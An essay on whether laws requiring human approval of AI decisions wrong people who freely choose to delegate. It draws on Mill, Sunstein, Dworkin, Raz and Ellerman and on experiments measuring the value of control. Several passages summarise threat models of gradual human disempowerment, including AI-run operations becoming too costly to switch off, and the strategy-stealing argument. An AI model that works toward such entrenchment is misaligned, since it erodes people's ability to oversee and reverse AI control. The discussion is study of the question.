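# The Liberty Objection to Banning Voluntary Delegation to AI

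## What does it mean to delegate a decision to AI, and why might a law forbid it?

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make a decision and act on it without a human approving that particular decision. Some writers on AI risk have proposed restricting it through human-involvement mandates, which are laws that require a person to make, review or approve every decision of a certain class, such as every dismissal or every large trade. Lawmakers could have several reasons for passing a mandate, including the errors that AI systems make. The reason considered here is that people and firms who want to keep deciding for themselves may lose out to competitors who delegate. The liberty objection is that a mandate wrongs those who would freely choose to delegate.

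### Delegation, advice and automation

A person delegates a decision to AI when she leaves a choice open and lets the system make it. If she asks a chatbot which fund to buy and then buys it herself, she has taken advice, and the decision is still hers however much she relied on the answer. A standing order that moves a fixed sum into the fund each month automates a task, because she decided in advance what the software would do.

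One product can offer automation, delegation and advice. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that the brokerage Robinhood opened AI trading agents to its roughly 29 million customers in late September 2026. A customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and types instructions in plain English. An instruction like "Buy $200 of Ford stock" is automation, while a "Loop" that looks for opportunities overnight is delegation. Customers can cap how much the agent trades at a time, and they can switch on a confirmation step that requires their approval for each transaction. With that step on, the customer is formally back to taking advice, though someone who taps "approve" forty times a day without reading is in practice still delegating. A mandate for share trading would in effect make the confirmation step compulsory.

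Delegating a decision means handing over authority as well as work. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat delegation as more than splitting a job into parts, because the delegator also assigns responsibility and accountability for the outcome. They classify delegated tasks by factors including how much autonomy the agent has, how closely someone monitors it, how serious a failure would be and whether anyone can undo the effects, and they give a financial trade as one example of an irreversible act. In practice, authority is easier to hand over than responsibility. Roberts finds it unclear who would be liable if an agent's trade went wrong, and Robinhood's position is that relying on an agent is like asking the internet or a friend.

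### A saver, a shop owner and an employer

One example of delegation is a saver who lets an AI agent manage her pension. The agent chooses the investments and buys and sells them, and she checks the balance now and then. A pension moves more slowly than a trading account, but the delegation is the same, and people already do it with trading accounts. According to Roberts, over 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for agents before the September launch, using a more technical version of the tool. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* reports that the head of the US business at Moomoo, a rival platform, expects agents to execute about 20% of trading volume by the end of the year.

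The second case is an owner who lets an agent run his shop's pricing and purchasing. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, has set up something close to this in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and two human employees to manage, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, decides the product range, prices and staff rota, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The founders helped with the lease and permits. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day.

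The third is an employer who lets an agent dismiss staff, and the same shop is the example. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that in August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent had lost track of the policy it had written and had to be reminded of it. It is hard to tell how far this was delegation in the strict sense. Andon Labs is the legal employer and had told reporters in April that nobody's livelihood depended "on an AI's judgment alone". Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for the startup. Still, the company let it be known that an AI had dismissed someone and treated this as a worthwhile result.

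The cases differ in who bears the consequences. If the saver's agent does badly, she bears most of the loss. The shop owner's agent also affects suppliers and customers. The dismissed worker is a third party in the full sense, meaning someone who is affected by a delegated decision but did not choose the delegation. The decision in his case is also almost entirely about him.

### The case for a mandate

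The argument starts from the premise that some people value deciding for themselves, and would value it even if a machine decided somewhat better. A shopkeeper may feel that choosing the stock is what it means to have a shop. An employer may think that whoever dismisses a worker owes it to him to do so face to face. The argument requires only that some people feel this way. How many do, and how much they would give up to keep deciding for themselves, are empirical questions.

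Deciding takes time, though. If the shop carries 400 products and the owner spends two minutes on each price, a full review takes him more than thirteen hours. A competitor's AI agent can do the same review every night and respond by morning to a supplier's discount that the owner won't notice until next week. The competitor also spends less on managers and can use some of the savings to lower prices. Customers who care about prices, but not about who sets them, gradually switch to the competitor.

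The competitive penalty is the business or influence the owner loses by keeping decisions in human hands while his rivals do not. He can accept a small penalty and keep doing things his own way, but a large one forces him to delegate or close, and his legal freedom to set his own prices becomes useless to him. A mandate that binds both him and his competitor removes the competitor's advantage. Where most owners would rather have kept deciding, and each delegates only because the others do, they face a collective-action problem, in which each does what is best for himself but all end up worse off than if none had delegated. John Stuart Mill made a similar argument about working hours.

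Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect the same thing across whole economies. Those who refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind, and AI decision-makers replace managers through small choices that each look sensible and save some time or money, though nobody set out to surrender authority. They also expect this to be hard to reverse, because once AI-run operations set the pace, keeping up takes more AI, people lose the skills they would need to take back control, and switching the systems off becomes too expensive to consider. If that is right, a society that waits to see whether it regrets delegating may find out too late to do much about it.

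All of this is a forecast, and the evidence so far is thin and mixed. Luna's shop lost about $13,000 in its early months, by bzh.life's figures. By September, a visitor's report shared in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. It would have been little threat to a human shopkeeper next door. But PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports brisk trade at a Stockholm café that the same startup handed to an agent. Two publicity-friendly experiments by one company cannot show how large the penalty is or will be. They suggest that it varies by trade and by year, and a mandate has no competitive harm to correct where the penalty is close to zero.

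The penalty also varies between the three cases, and is easiest to see for the shop. It is slight for the saver, whose pension does not shrink when a neighbour's agent earns more. Hindustan Times quotes a 19-year-old who says he grew his account from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months, with an agent running one of his options strategies. Whoever took the other side of his trades may have lost money, but someone with an index fund and a thirty-year horizon hardly competes with him.

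### Could the holdouts use AI of their own?

An obvious reply is that nobody needs protection from rivals with AI if everyone can have an AI just as good. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019), discusses the general form of this idea for competition between humans and unaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from what people want). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use.

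He supports it with a symmetry argument that he credits to Jessica Taylor. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. Divide the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, each should end up with as much as the AI, and humanity should keep 99%. Copying the AI looks easy for most ways of gathering resources. For example, an aligned AI can make the same investments as the unaligned one and put the money in a different bank account.

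The same reasoning applies to competition between people. If we replace the unaligned AI with a rival who delegates everything, the assumption implies that the shopkeeper can match him by getting a good agent of his own. This is correct if the shopkeeper wants profit, or wants his family to have the shop in thirty years, and in those cases he doesn't need a law.

The post lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and the relevant one here is the last, that people care about things other than their influence over the future. If an AI with 1% of resources spends everything on gaining influence while humans spend a tenth of what they have, the AI's share comes to about 9% (1 out of 10.9), which the post rounds to 10%. Taxes on savers might recover some of that. Preferences about how to acquire resources are a harder problem, because an agent without them can pull ahead. A shopkeeper who wants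 to set his own prices has such a preference. The winning strategy is to stop setting them himself, so he can copy it only by giving up what he wanted to keep. A better AI does not help, because his preference is what holds him back, not the quality of the AI.

This may describe fewer people than it first seems. In the comments under the post, another researcher, Wei Dai, argued that an AI which respects its user's short-term preferences will struggle to compete with one that does not. paulfchristiano answered that he had broader preferences in mind, such as making money and then making sure "that I remain in control of that company and its profits". A person with those preferences can let an AI set every price and still control the company. Strategy-stealing breaks down for people who want to make the decisions themselves. paulfchristiano did not expect such complications to have a large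 quantitative effect, though he was not confident of this. He allowed that strong scruples probably do break the assumption "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous". He closes with the milder point that a majority need not copy a minority that is doing something bad, because the majority can stop it. A human-involvement mandate is one way to do so, but the liberty objection disputes whether the people it stops are doing anything bad.

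### The economic argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the competitive penalty can harm far more people than the shopkeepers it ruins. It argues that economies serve human wants tolerably well partly because they depend on humans. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output and pay for labour about 60%, so most of what the economy produces is made for people who earned the money to buy it. If AI replaces their labour, their wages disappear, and so does their spending unless governments redistribute on a scale never tried before. If AI also takes over investment, hiring and the choice of suppliers, fewer of the remaining decisions involve anyone who cares how people fare.

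Competition pushes firms to delegate decisions to AI, because firms that keep strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage against those that cede substantial control, and might become uncompetitive. AI labour also attracts investors because it is easy to copy and works without rest. Workers and firms that expect a skill to become obsolete stop investing in it, which makes it obsolete sooner. Part of the disadvantage comes from the law itself, since human labour carries minimum wages, social contributions and income tax, while AI systems bore few equivalent costs when the paper appeared. Lawmakers could reduce that part by changing taxes, without forbidding anyone to delegate.

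Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable through capital or public payments, but their influence over the economy shrinks. In the worse one, AI-run activity outbids them for land, energy and raw materials, and they struggle to meet basic needs. The paper makes parallel arguments about culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues infer both economic scenarios from incentives and present no measurements of firms losing out because of human oversight.

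Their remedies fall into four groups: measuring human influence, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening that of humans, and researching how to keep whole societies aligned with human interests. The second group includes mandated human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in particular domains, restrictions on AI owning assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue that would also subsidise human participation. Their hopes for mandated oversight are modest. Every such measure gives up some value, and the more it gives up, the stronger the incentive to evade it. Countries that decline to adopt it may also grow richer than those that do. They expect measures of this kind to serve "mostly as stopgaps" until more durable ones are developed. The third group includes developing AI delegates that can advocate faithfully for people's interests and keep up with the competition,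 which a broad ban on delegation could also outlaw.

### The liberty objection

The objection draws on three older ideas. Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may use power against a person's will only to prevent harm to others. Paternalism is interference with someone's choice for that person's own good. It is soft if the choice is not fully informed or voluntary, and hard if it is both. Freedom of contract is the liberty to make binding agreements on terms the parties choose.

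The saver can object that she has compared the agents, set a limit on what hers may trade, and concluded that she has better uses for her evenings. The money and the risk are hers, and a law that makes her approve each trade forces on her a kind of control that she considered and turned down. If the law is meant to make her better off, it is hard paternalism. If it is meant to protect people who want to go on deciding but would lose out by doing so while she delegates, it burdens her for the sake of a preference she does not share. The shop owner can add that his contract with a software supplier takes nothing from his rivals that they had a right to. They lose customers, as they would to any better-run shop, and the law does not ordinarily treat that as an injury. Both can say that choosing to delegate is itself a decision, and that someone who values deciding for oneself has little standing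 to overrule it. The employer can less easily make these arguments, because the job his agent takes away belongs to somebody else.

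## Is it paternalistic to stop people delegating their own decisions?

The saver who lets an agent run her pension has the best claim to be left alone, because she bears most of the loss if it trades badly. Her objection to a mandate that makes her approve every trade rests on five premises:

1. The decision affects mainly the saver herself.
2. She is a competent adult, and she delegates knowingly and voluntarily.
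3. Choosing to let someone or something else decide is a use of her freedom, and deserves the same respect as her other choices.
4. The mandate overrides that choice for her own good.
5. To override a competent adult's informed and voluntary choice for her own good, where the effects fall mainly on her, is to wrong her.

It follows that the mandate wrongs her, so anyone who defends it has to reject at least one premise. The first is hard to attack in this case, because every trade has someone on the other side, whether she or her agent makes it.

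### Mill's principle

The fifth premise comes from Mill's harm principle. Mill wrote that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for society to restrain him. Other people may argue with him, warn him or beg him to reconsider, but they may not force him. Mill restricted the principle to people of mature faculties, which excluded children and whole societies that he considered backward.

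Mill thought that some losses do not justify interference. People who win a contested post or succeed in a crowded profession gain from others' disappointment, but Mill held that the losers have no right to be protected from this unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery. By that standard, a saver does not wrong her neighbour if her agent earns more than he does.

Mill defended the harm principle by its effects on human well-being rather than by appeal to abstract rights. His two main reasons were that a person usually knows her circumstances and what she wants better than officials do, and that people develop judgement and character by choosing. Both reasons usually support leaving people alone, but they conflict when someone wants to hand a decision over. She is probably right that her evenings are worth more to her than making her own trades if she knows her own interests best,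 but she may be giving up something valuable if choosing is good for her character.

### Choosing not to choose

*Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein, 2014) argues that requiring people to choose for themselves can be paternalistic. Sunstein, a legal scholar and co-author of *Nudge*, observes that people often want someone they trust to decide for them, and may pay well for it, because their attention is limited or because they know how little they know. He calls it choice-requiring paternalism when an institution overrides that wish and makes them choose. This is the mild kind of paternalism he calls libertarian only if people may still decline and take a default. Supporters of a rule that savers must pick their own investments can describe it as a defence of choice because, unlike a ban on a drug, it leaves every fund available, but Sunstein rejects that description.

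Sunstein's *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* (2017) develops this argument more fully. People who oppose paternalism usually appeal to welfare or autonomy, and Sunstein applies both to people who would rather not choose. His welfare example is Jones, who expects to choose his retirement plan badly and would prefer a default picked by a specialist. If Jones is the best judge of his own interests, he is presumably also the best judge of whether to make this decision. His autonomy example is Winston, who decides to let somebody else choose his insurance or credit card. Sunstein asks whether refusing Winston honours his dignity or insults it. People face many decisions and may want to save their attention for the few they care about.

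The philosopher Gerald Dworkin held a similar view. He understood autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and endorse or change them. On this view, someone who, after reflection, wants to do whatever her doctor orders can be as autonomous as someone who wants to weigh each order herself.

Sunstein's examples are mostly single choices with a default, such as a health plan, an energy tariff or a privacy setting. The saver's agent makes hundreds of choices, many in markets she did not foresee when she switched it on, so she is consenting to much more than Jones is. Still, people who hire a fund manager with full discretion do the same, and few would call that a failure to exercise their freedom, so the third premise seems sound for the saver.

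### What a ban would cost her

Sunstein's test for whether to insist that people choose for themselves depends largely on decision costs and error costs. Decision costs are the time, effort and money spent making the decision, and error costs are the losses from deciding badly. The figures below are invented and cover one year of managing the pension.

| | Time and fees | Expected errors | Total |
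|---|---|---|---|
| The saver decides | $400 | $300 | $700 |
| The agent decides | $20 | $350 | $370 |

The agent makes slightly worse decisions than she does, which costs her $50 in errors, but it saves her $380 in time and effort. A ban on delegating therefore costs her $330 a year.

That sum leaves out the value she gets from deciding for herself. If that value is *v* dollars a year, the ban costs her $330 − *v*, or $230 when *v* is $100. If *v* is more than $330, she would never have switched the agent on, so the ban changes nothing for her. If she dislikes deciding, *v* is negative and the ban costs her more than $330.

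Her $350 estimate of what the agent's errors cost her is the figure she is least able to check. But the errors would have to cost more than $680, almost twice her estimate, before delegating became the worse option. A weak mandate, which she could satisfy by tapping "approve" without reading, would cost her much less than $330, but it wouldn't help her because the agent would still make the same errors.

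The autonomy argument does not depend on these numbers. If she has the right to run her own affairs, she has it even when the total weighs against her choice.

### What people pay to keep control

Economists have tried to measure *v*, the value of deciding for oneself, apart from the outcome. This is difficult because people usually also expect to choose better than a delegate would, and an experiment has to separate that practical reason for keeping a decision from *v*.

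Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value control for its own sake. Each participant could keep the right to choose a project and the effort to put into it, or delegate that right to an agent. Participants stated the least effort they would require of the agent before delegating, which is the point where keeping and delegating were equally attractive to them. At that point, each option amounts to a gamble with known odds and payoffs. In a second stage, participants put a price on the same gambles with no decision attached. If control had no value of its own, the two prices would match. Participants valued the gamble from delegating about 17% more on average, which means that they had demanded extra money before they would give up control.

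Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. The researchers also asked participants how likely each answer was to be right. Given those beliefs, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions, but the participants did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings on the bets to stay in control. A 2012 draft of the paper instead compared participants with money-maximisers whose beliefs were accurate. The draft attributed some of the gap to overconfidence, but only a taste for control could explain 34% of it.

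Both results are averages, so they don't show the people who matter most here. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) used a simpler method that shows how people differ. They recruited 1,422 people online. Each participant first made ten choices between two lotteries while the top prize of one lottery changed, which let the researchers estimate the prize at which she valued both equally. With the prize set at that level, she could then either choose between the lotteries herself at a price or leave the choice to an anonymous participant. If both lotteries are worth *U* to her and choosing is worth *d*, then choosing at price *p* gives her *U* + *d* − *p*, while delegating gives her *U*. She is indifferent when *p* = *d*, so the price at which she switches equals the value she puts on choosing.

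Of the participants, 53.8% would pay to choose for themselves, 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose, and 19.1% would pay for neither. Those who wanted to choose would pay 14% of the lottery's expected value on average, and those who wanted to delegate would pay 9%. Counting payments to delegate as negative, the average across all participants was 5%. Some participants chose inconsistently, but the average among the most consistent half was similar, at 5.6%.

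The lottery was worth less than £1.35, so the 14% comes to less than 20 pence, and we can't infer from it how much a saver would pay to run her own pension. Freundt and colleagues warn that the preference may depend heavily on context. In a version where a coin toss replaced the human delegate, the average willingness to pay to choose fell by half, though 46.7% of participants would still pay something. People may therefore be paying partly to keep another person out of their affairs. It is hard to guess whether they would respond to an AI agent more as they do to a stranger or as they do to a coin toss.

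In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task an AI agent should do if it could do all of it. The survey ran from April to July 2026, and each person answered for nine tasks, drawn from 45 in areas such as travel, health and money. Respondents chose "none" in 16.0% of answers and "the entire amount" in 15.0%. The rest fell in between, with "a moderate amount" and "a lot" at about a quarter each.

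On personal finance, 18.7% of respondents (about 54 people) wanted no automation and 17.0% (about 49) wanted the whole task automated. The finance tasks were ones like budgeting and cancelling subscriptions, and none involved investing a pension. The answers were hypothetical, and 62% of the group felt positive or very positive about AI, so a broader sample might be warier.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", where the AI does much of the work and a human keeps the final say. One respondent, for example, wanted an agent to find appointment times and ask before booking. But when people who wanted some automation described in their own words how it should work, only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a veto. The question did not prompt them to, so the true share who want a veto is probably higher. Someone who wants a confirmation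 step can also switch it on for herself without wanting the law to require it for everybody.

### Whose good is the law for?

The fourth premise is about the lawmaker's reason, which the wording of a statute may not reveal. In his 1972 essay "Paternalism", Dworkin defined a restriction as paternalistic only if the reason for it refers solely to the good of the person whose liberty is restricted. A rule that a human must approve every trade is therefore paternalistic if parliament passes it because savers will regret trusting agents, but not if parliament fears that thousands of similar agents will all sell on the same morning and crash the market, or wants to protect people who would lose out by continuing to make their own decisions. The rule may still be wrong for other reasons.

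Sunstein also defines paternalism by the reason for interfering with a choice. He accepts that the autonomy argument may not be decisive where a choice harms others or creates a collective-action problem. The saver can still object to a law that burdens her for other people's benefit, but she needs a different argument.

The paternalism remains even if the law makes the broker responsible. Dworkin called a law "impure" paternalism when it restricts one group to protect another from its own choices. A ban on making cigarettes, for example, restricts manufacturers for the good of smokers. A law that forbade Robinhood to offer agents without a confirmation step would also be impure paternalism if its purpose was to protect the customers who want such agents.

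Joel Feinberg recognised in *Harm to Self* (1986) that laws often have mixed reasons. A helmet law protects motorcyclists and also saves the public the cost of treating their injuries. For such laws, it helps to ask whether the reason that concerns other people would be enough without the paternalistic one. For pensions, that reason looks weak, because savers who decide for themselves face only a slight competitive disadvantage. The danger of a crash is a better reason, but it supports limits on how agents trade, such as caps on the size and speed of their orders, more than a rule that a saver with a modest pension must approve each purchase.

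Investors have long hired human managers who trade for them without asking first. If a law allows this and bans only delegation to AI, its purpose can't be to make investors decide for themselves. It might be to protect them from AI's errors, which is still paternalistic, or to protect the managers' jobs, which is not. A law that also banned human managers from trading at their own discretion would at least be consistent, but hardly anyone proposes that.

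### Does she know what she is choosing?

A soft paternalist accepts the fifth premise but disputes the second. Feinberg held that the state may stop someone from harming herself only if her choice is substantially involuntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. Mill gave the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. Once he knows about the danger, he may cross if the collapse is only a risk.

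The saver may be in a similar position. She may not know how often the agent errs, and it has no thirty-year record for her to check. The company may have misled her, or designed the agent to trade more than suits her because it earns money from the trades. She may also be delegating out of habit. It is easy to leave the agent running without reconsidering, because it saves her an hour tonight and she won't feel the losses from a bad allocation until retirement.

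Sunstein accepts that people sometimes delegate by mistake. They may overreact to one bad decision of their own, or give too much weight to the immediate effort of choosing and too little to its later benefits. He answers that opponents of paternalism would normally respond to such mistakes by giving people better information, and that in the abstract there is no reason to think people are especially error-prone when they choose not to choose. They may even be unusually reliable then, since people tend to be overconfident and are therefore more likely to keep decisions they ought to hand over. The 2012 draft by Owens and his co-authors gives this some support, because its overconfident participants bet on themselves too often.

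The phrase "in the abstract" is the weak part of this answer. AI agents are new products, and many of their users are still learning what they do. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, trust in the agent was strongly associated with how much people wanted to delegate. After adjusting for other factors, people who scored one point higher on a five-point trust scale wanted about half a point more automation. That is reassuring if the trust comes from experience, but if a company can produce it with a friendly interface, people's willingness to delegate is weak evidence that delegating serves them.

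Sunstein has since acknowledged much of this danger in *Brave new world?* (2025), which discusses AI systems that guide consumer choices, or "choice engines". He argues that they could help people overcome ignorance and bias while leaving them free to choose. But he warns that they may be biased themselves, and that self-interested companies may use them to exploit customers. He says the law needs safeguards against deception and manipulation.

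All of this supports rules about disclosure, conflicts of interest and sales practices. Lawmakers could also require a trial period, or make the saver confirm once a year that she still wants the agent. A permanent ban is harder to defend on soft-paternalist grounds, because it also binds people who understand the risk and accept it. It could be defensible if almost everyone who delegated was badly mistaken and no warning worked, since protecting them might then justify the burden on the few who understood. Those conditions are demanding, and there is no evidence yet that they hold for pension agents. Dworkin accepted some paternalism, arguing that rational people would agree in advance to some protection from their own mistakes, especially dangerous and irreversible ones. But he would have put the burden of proof on the state, and he argued that it must use a less restrictive method if there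 is one, even at greater expense.

### Decisions that matter because they are one's own

Even if the agent is reliable and the saver knows it, someone might think she should decide for herself, because the importance of some decisions lies largely in who makes them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority allows for this. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority's claim on a person normally depends on whether she would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying its directives than by trying to work things out herself. In a later essay, he separately stated a further condition, that getting the decision right must matter more than making it oneself.

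A doctor's instructions about a dose of medicine meet that condition. For most of us, a system that predicted happy marriages better than people do would not meet it, because we think a person should choose her own husband even if she chooses worse. Raz was writing about authorities, governments above all, but his condition is a useful guide to what people should delegate to an agent. It suggests that the saver can delegate her trades without much loss, since choosing between two bond funds shapes few people's lives. Someone who has followed the markets for forty years and loves it may have good reason to make the same choice personally, even if the agent would choose better.

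Raz's condition limits the state's authority too, so it does not give the state a reason to force her. She has good reason to decide for herself how much attention her pension deserves, even if a ministry could decide better. Raz thought governments should help people live autonomous lives, but he was wary of using coercion to do so because it takes away some of the autonomy it is meant to promote. On his view, a government that wants people to understand their pensions would do better to pay for lessons.

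Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* gives a more worrying account of what delegation does to a person. It criticises Sunstein's "Liberal AI", another paper on choice engines, for relying on only one of Mill's reasons for liberty, that people know their own interests best. That reason weakens if AI comes to know those interests better than they do. Mill also valued liberty because making choices develops character, and that reason remains. He wrote that judgement and the other human faculties "are exercised only in making a choice".

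The essay distinguishes agency, the ability to get what you want, from autonomy, setting the standards by which you decide what to want. A choice engine can increase agency while it erodes autonomy. At first a person's preferences are her own, and the engine's advice serves them well. By the tenth time, earlier advice has partly shaped her preferences, and the engine's recommendations suit her because she has learned to want them. She can still refuse the advice, but she has fewer and fewer standards of her own to judge it by. Cosmos Institute calls this "constitutional drift".

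This is a real difficulty for the second premise, because the longer she delegates, the less we can learn from her consent or her contentment with the agent. How far it applies depends on what she hands over. A saver who tells her agent to aim for a certain income at 67, and never to hold more than 60% in shares, has delegated the means and kept the goal. If she asks it what to live for, she has given up much more. The essay grants that delegating a single decision has a trivial effect, and is concerned with someone who hands over every significant choice for a decade.

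It still doesn't follow that the law should stop her. A law that stops her because delegating stunts her character is for her own good, so the fourth premise holds. Mill thought that making choices forms character, yet he opposed compulsion. A compulsory approval button would also train judgement poorly, since people can press it without thinking. The drift argument better supports rules that make her reconsider her goals now and then, and keeping delegation revocable so that she can act on her conclusions.

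### One rule for people who differ

A ban on delegating changes the behavior only of people who would otherwise delegate, and they are mostly the people who value control least. This weakens the support a lawmaker might find for a uniform mandate in the experiments, which suggest that most people value control a little. Suppose three savers have the same invented costs as before, so that each saves $330 a year by delegating, and differ only in how much they value deciding.

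| Value of deciding, per year | Without a ban | Cost of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | decides | $0 |
| $100 | delegates | $230 |
| −$100 | delegates | $430 |

Although the three savers value deciding at about $167 a year on average, the ban makes two of them worse off and none better off. The first saver gains nothing because she was already deciding, and with pensions she loses little when the other two delegate. The result could change if their delegating made it harder for her to keep deciding, as it may in the shop case.

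People also differ in how well they understand what they are delegating, and this counts against leaving everyone alone. An AI agent may suit a saver who has read its trading record and harm one who chose it because of an advertisement. A uniform ban protects the uninformed saver by overriding the informed saver's choice. Disclosure and a trial period help the uninformed saver and barely inconvenience the informed one.

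Preferences also vary by subject. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, 31.8% wanted no automation of mental health and emotional support tasks, compared with 10.4% for travel. A law requiring human approval for every delegated decision would apply the same rule to both. But 10.0% wanted the AI to do the whole task even for mental health and emotional support, so a mandate limited to that subject would still override some people's preferences about their own lives.

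## May people give up a decision for good?

So far the saver could switch her agent off whenever she liked. Suppose a provider offers her lower fees if she gives its agent control of her pension for life, with no right to cancel. She is competent, has read the terms and wants the discount, so her objection to interference seems as good as before. But Mill, on whom that objection relies most heavily, would let the law refuse to enforce the agreement.

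### Mill on selling oneself

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill asks why the law should void a contract in which a person willingly sells himself into slavery. Mill normally leaves voluntary choices alone, partly because choosing something is evidence that a person finds it desirable, or at least bearable. A man who sells himself uses his liberty once and gives up every later use of it. Because he can't leave, his staying is no evidence that slavery suits him. The reasons for respecting his choices therefore don't support the sale, and Mill concludes that freedom cannot require "that he should be free not to be free".

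Mill thought these reasons applied well beyond slavery, although ordinary life constantly requires people to accept some limits on their freedom. The Prussian thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt had argued that no contract for personal services should bind anyone beyond a limited time. Mill went nearly as far, suggesting that people should have some freedom to withdraw from any contract that isn't about money or money's worth. He added that someone who withdraws may owe a good deal to those who built their plans on his promise. He thought this mattered greatly to what the person ought to do, but should make little difference to what the law allows.

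Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, gives another reason, which applies to much smaller commitments. The law lets people judge their own interests because they judge from experience, especially present experience. A saver who renews her agent's contract each year has seen how it performs. If she signs for life, she decides before she has that experience and can't act on it later. Mill thought her original agreement would then be almost no evidence that the contract was good for her, particularly if she was young and didn't really know what she was agreeing to. He thought the law should not enforce permanent obligations that a person cannot competently judge. Where it did enforce one, it should ensure that she had thought it through, and an impartial authority should be able to release her if she made a good enough case.

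The lifetime pension contract does badly on this test. At thirty, the saver would be judging how an agent will invest when she is sixty, by which time the provider will probably have replaced the underlying model many times. Mill made an exception for money, but it makes most sense for a debt or a sale, where she knows the sum on the day she signs. Although a pension is money, managing it for life is a continuing arrangement, which is what the argument from experience is about.

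She may also want to bind herself. If she knows that she panics when markets fall, she has a good reason to stop herself from interfering with the agent during a crash. A lock of a few months would do that. Mill's worry is slight for a lock that short, because she will soon be able to act on what she has learned, but it grows as the lock gets longer.

Refusing to enforce a permanent contract also costs her much less than a ban on delegation. In the earlier invented example, a ban cost her $330 a year if she put no value on deciding for herself. Without an enforceable contract, she can still leave the agent running until she dies. If the provider would have taken $40 a year off its fees for a lifetime commitment, she loses at most that discount.

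### Delegating a power and alienating it

Ellerman (2005) argues in *Translatio versus Concessio* that the contrast between consent and coercion leaves out part of the history of liberal thought, because some defenders of slavery and autocracy also appealed to consent. They claimed that slaves and subjects had openly or implicitly agreed to their position. The movements against slavery and for democracy therefore needed to argue that some contracts are invalid even when both sides enter them voluntarily.

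A person who delegates a power still owns it and can take it back, while a person who alienates it transfers it for good. *Does classical liberalism imply democracy?* (Ellerman, 2015) traces this distinction to a medieval dispute about Roman law. A Roman legal text held that the people had yielded all their power to the emperor, and jurists disagreed about whether the people had given it away or only lent it. Those who thought the people had lent it, such as Marsilius of Padua, could treat a ruler as an official whom the people might dismiss.

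Ellerman argues that nobody can transfer decisions about her own actions to someone else, even if she wants to. When one person sells another a shovel, the buyer decides how to use it and is responsible for the results. When a person tries to sell himself, the most he can do is agree to follow the buyer's instructions. He still takes part in every decision by choosing to obey, and he shares responsibility for what the two of them do. The law recognises this by holding both guilty when a servant helps his master commit a crime. An Alabama court before the Civil War regarded slaves as persons when they committed crimes and as things in civil matters. For Ellerman, a contract that turns a person into a thing is a legal fiction, because the transfer it describes never takes place.

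Ellerman's argument proves more than most people will accept. It doesn't depend on the length of the contract, so he applies it to ordinary employment too, where he thinks it is a legal fiction that workers rent out their actions. Most people would say that a job differs from slavery mainly because an employee can resign. Mill's arguments fit that judgement better because they depend on whether the person can get out of the arrangement.

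Ellerman's argument also has little force against handing over a pension. Savings and shop stock are like the shovel, and their owner can permanently transfer decisions about them, as she does when she sells them or gives them away. The argument does apply to someone who promises to obey an AI system in her own conduct, such as where she lives or whom she marries, because she would still be the one acting, whatever the contract said.

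When someone sells a shovel, responsibility for its use passes to the buyer, but responsibility for a saver's decisions would not pass to the AI that makes them. The saver or the provider would still bear the losses, and whichever of them has to pay for the AI's mistakes has a strong reason to keep the power to stop it.

### The libertarian reply

Unlike Mill, the philosopher Robert Nozick believed that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery (*Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, 1974). Long explains in *Slavery contracts and inalienable rights* that libertarians who reach this view reason that a person owns herself and an owner may sell what she owns. If that reasoning is right, a lifetime contract that covers only a pension is also permissible.

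Economists have a version of the same reply. If buyer and seller both expect to gain from a contract and it harms nobody else, forbidding it wastes the gain. Ellerman quotes the economist Carl Christ, who testified to Congress that an optimal allocation of resources requires, among other things, the freedom to sell or mortgage one's own person.

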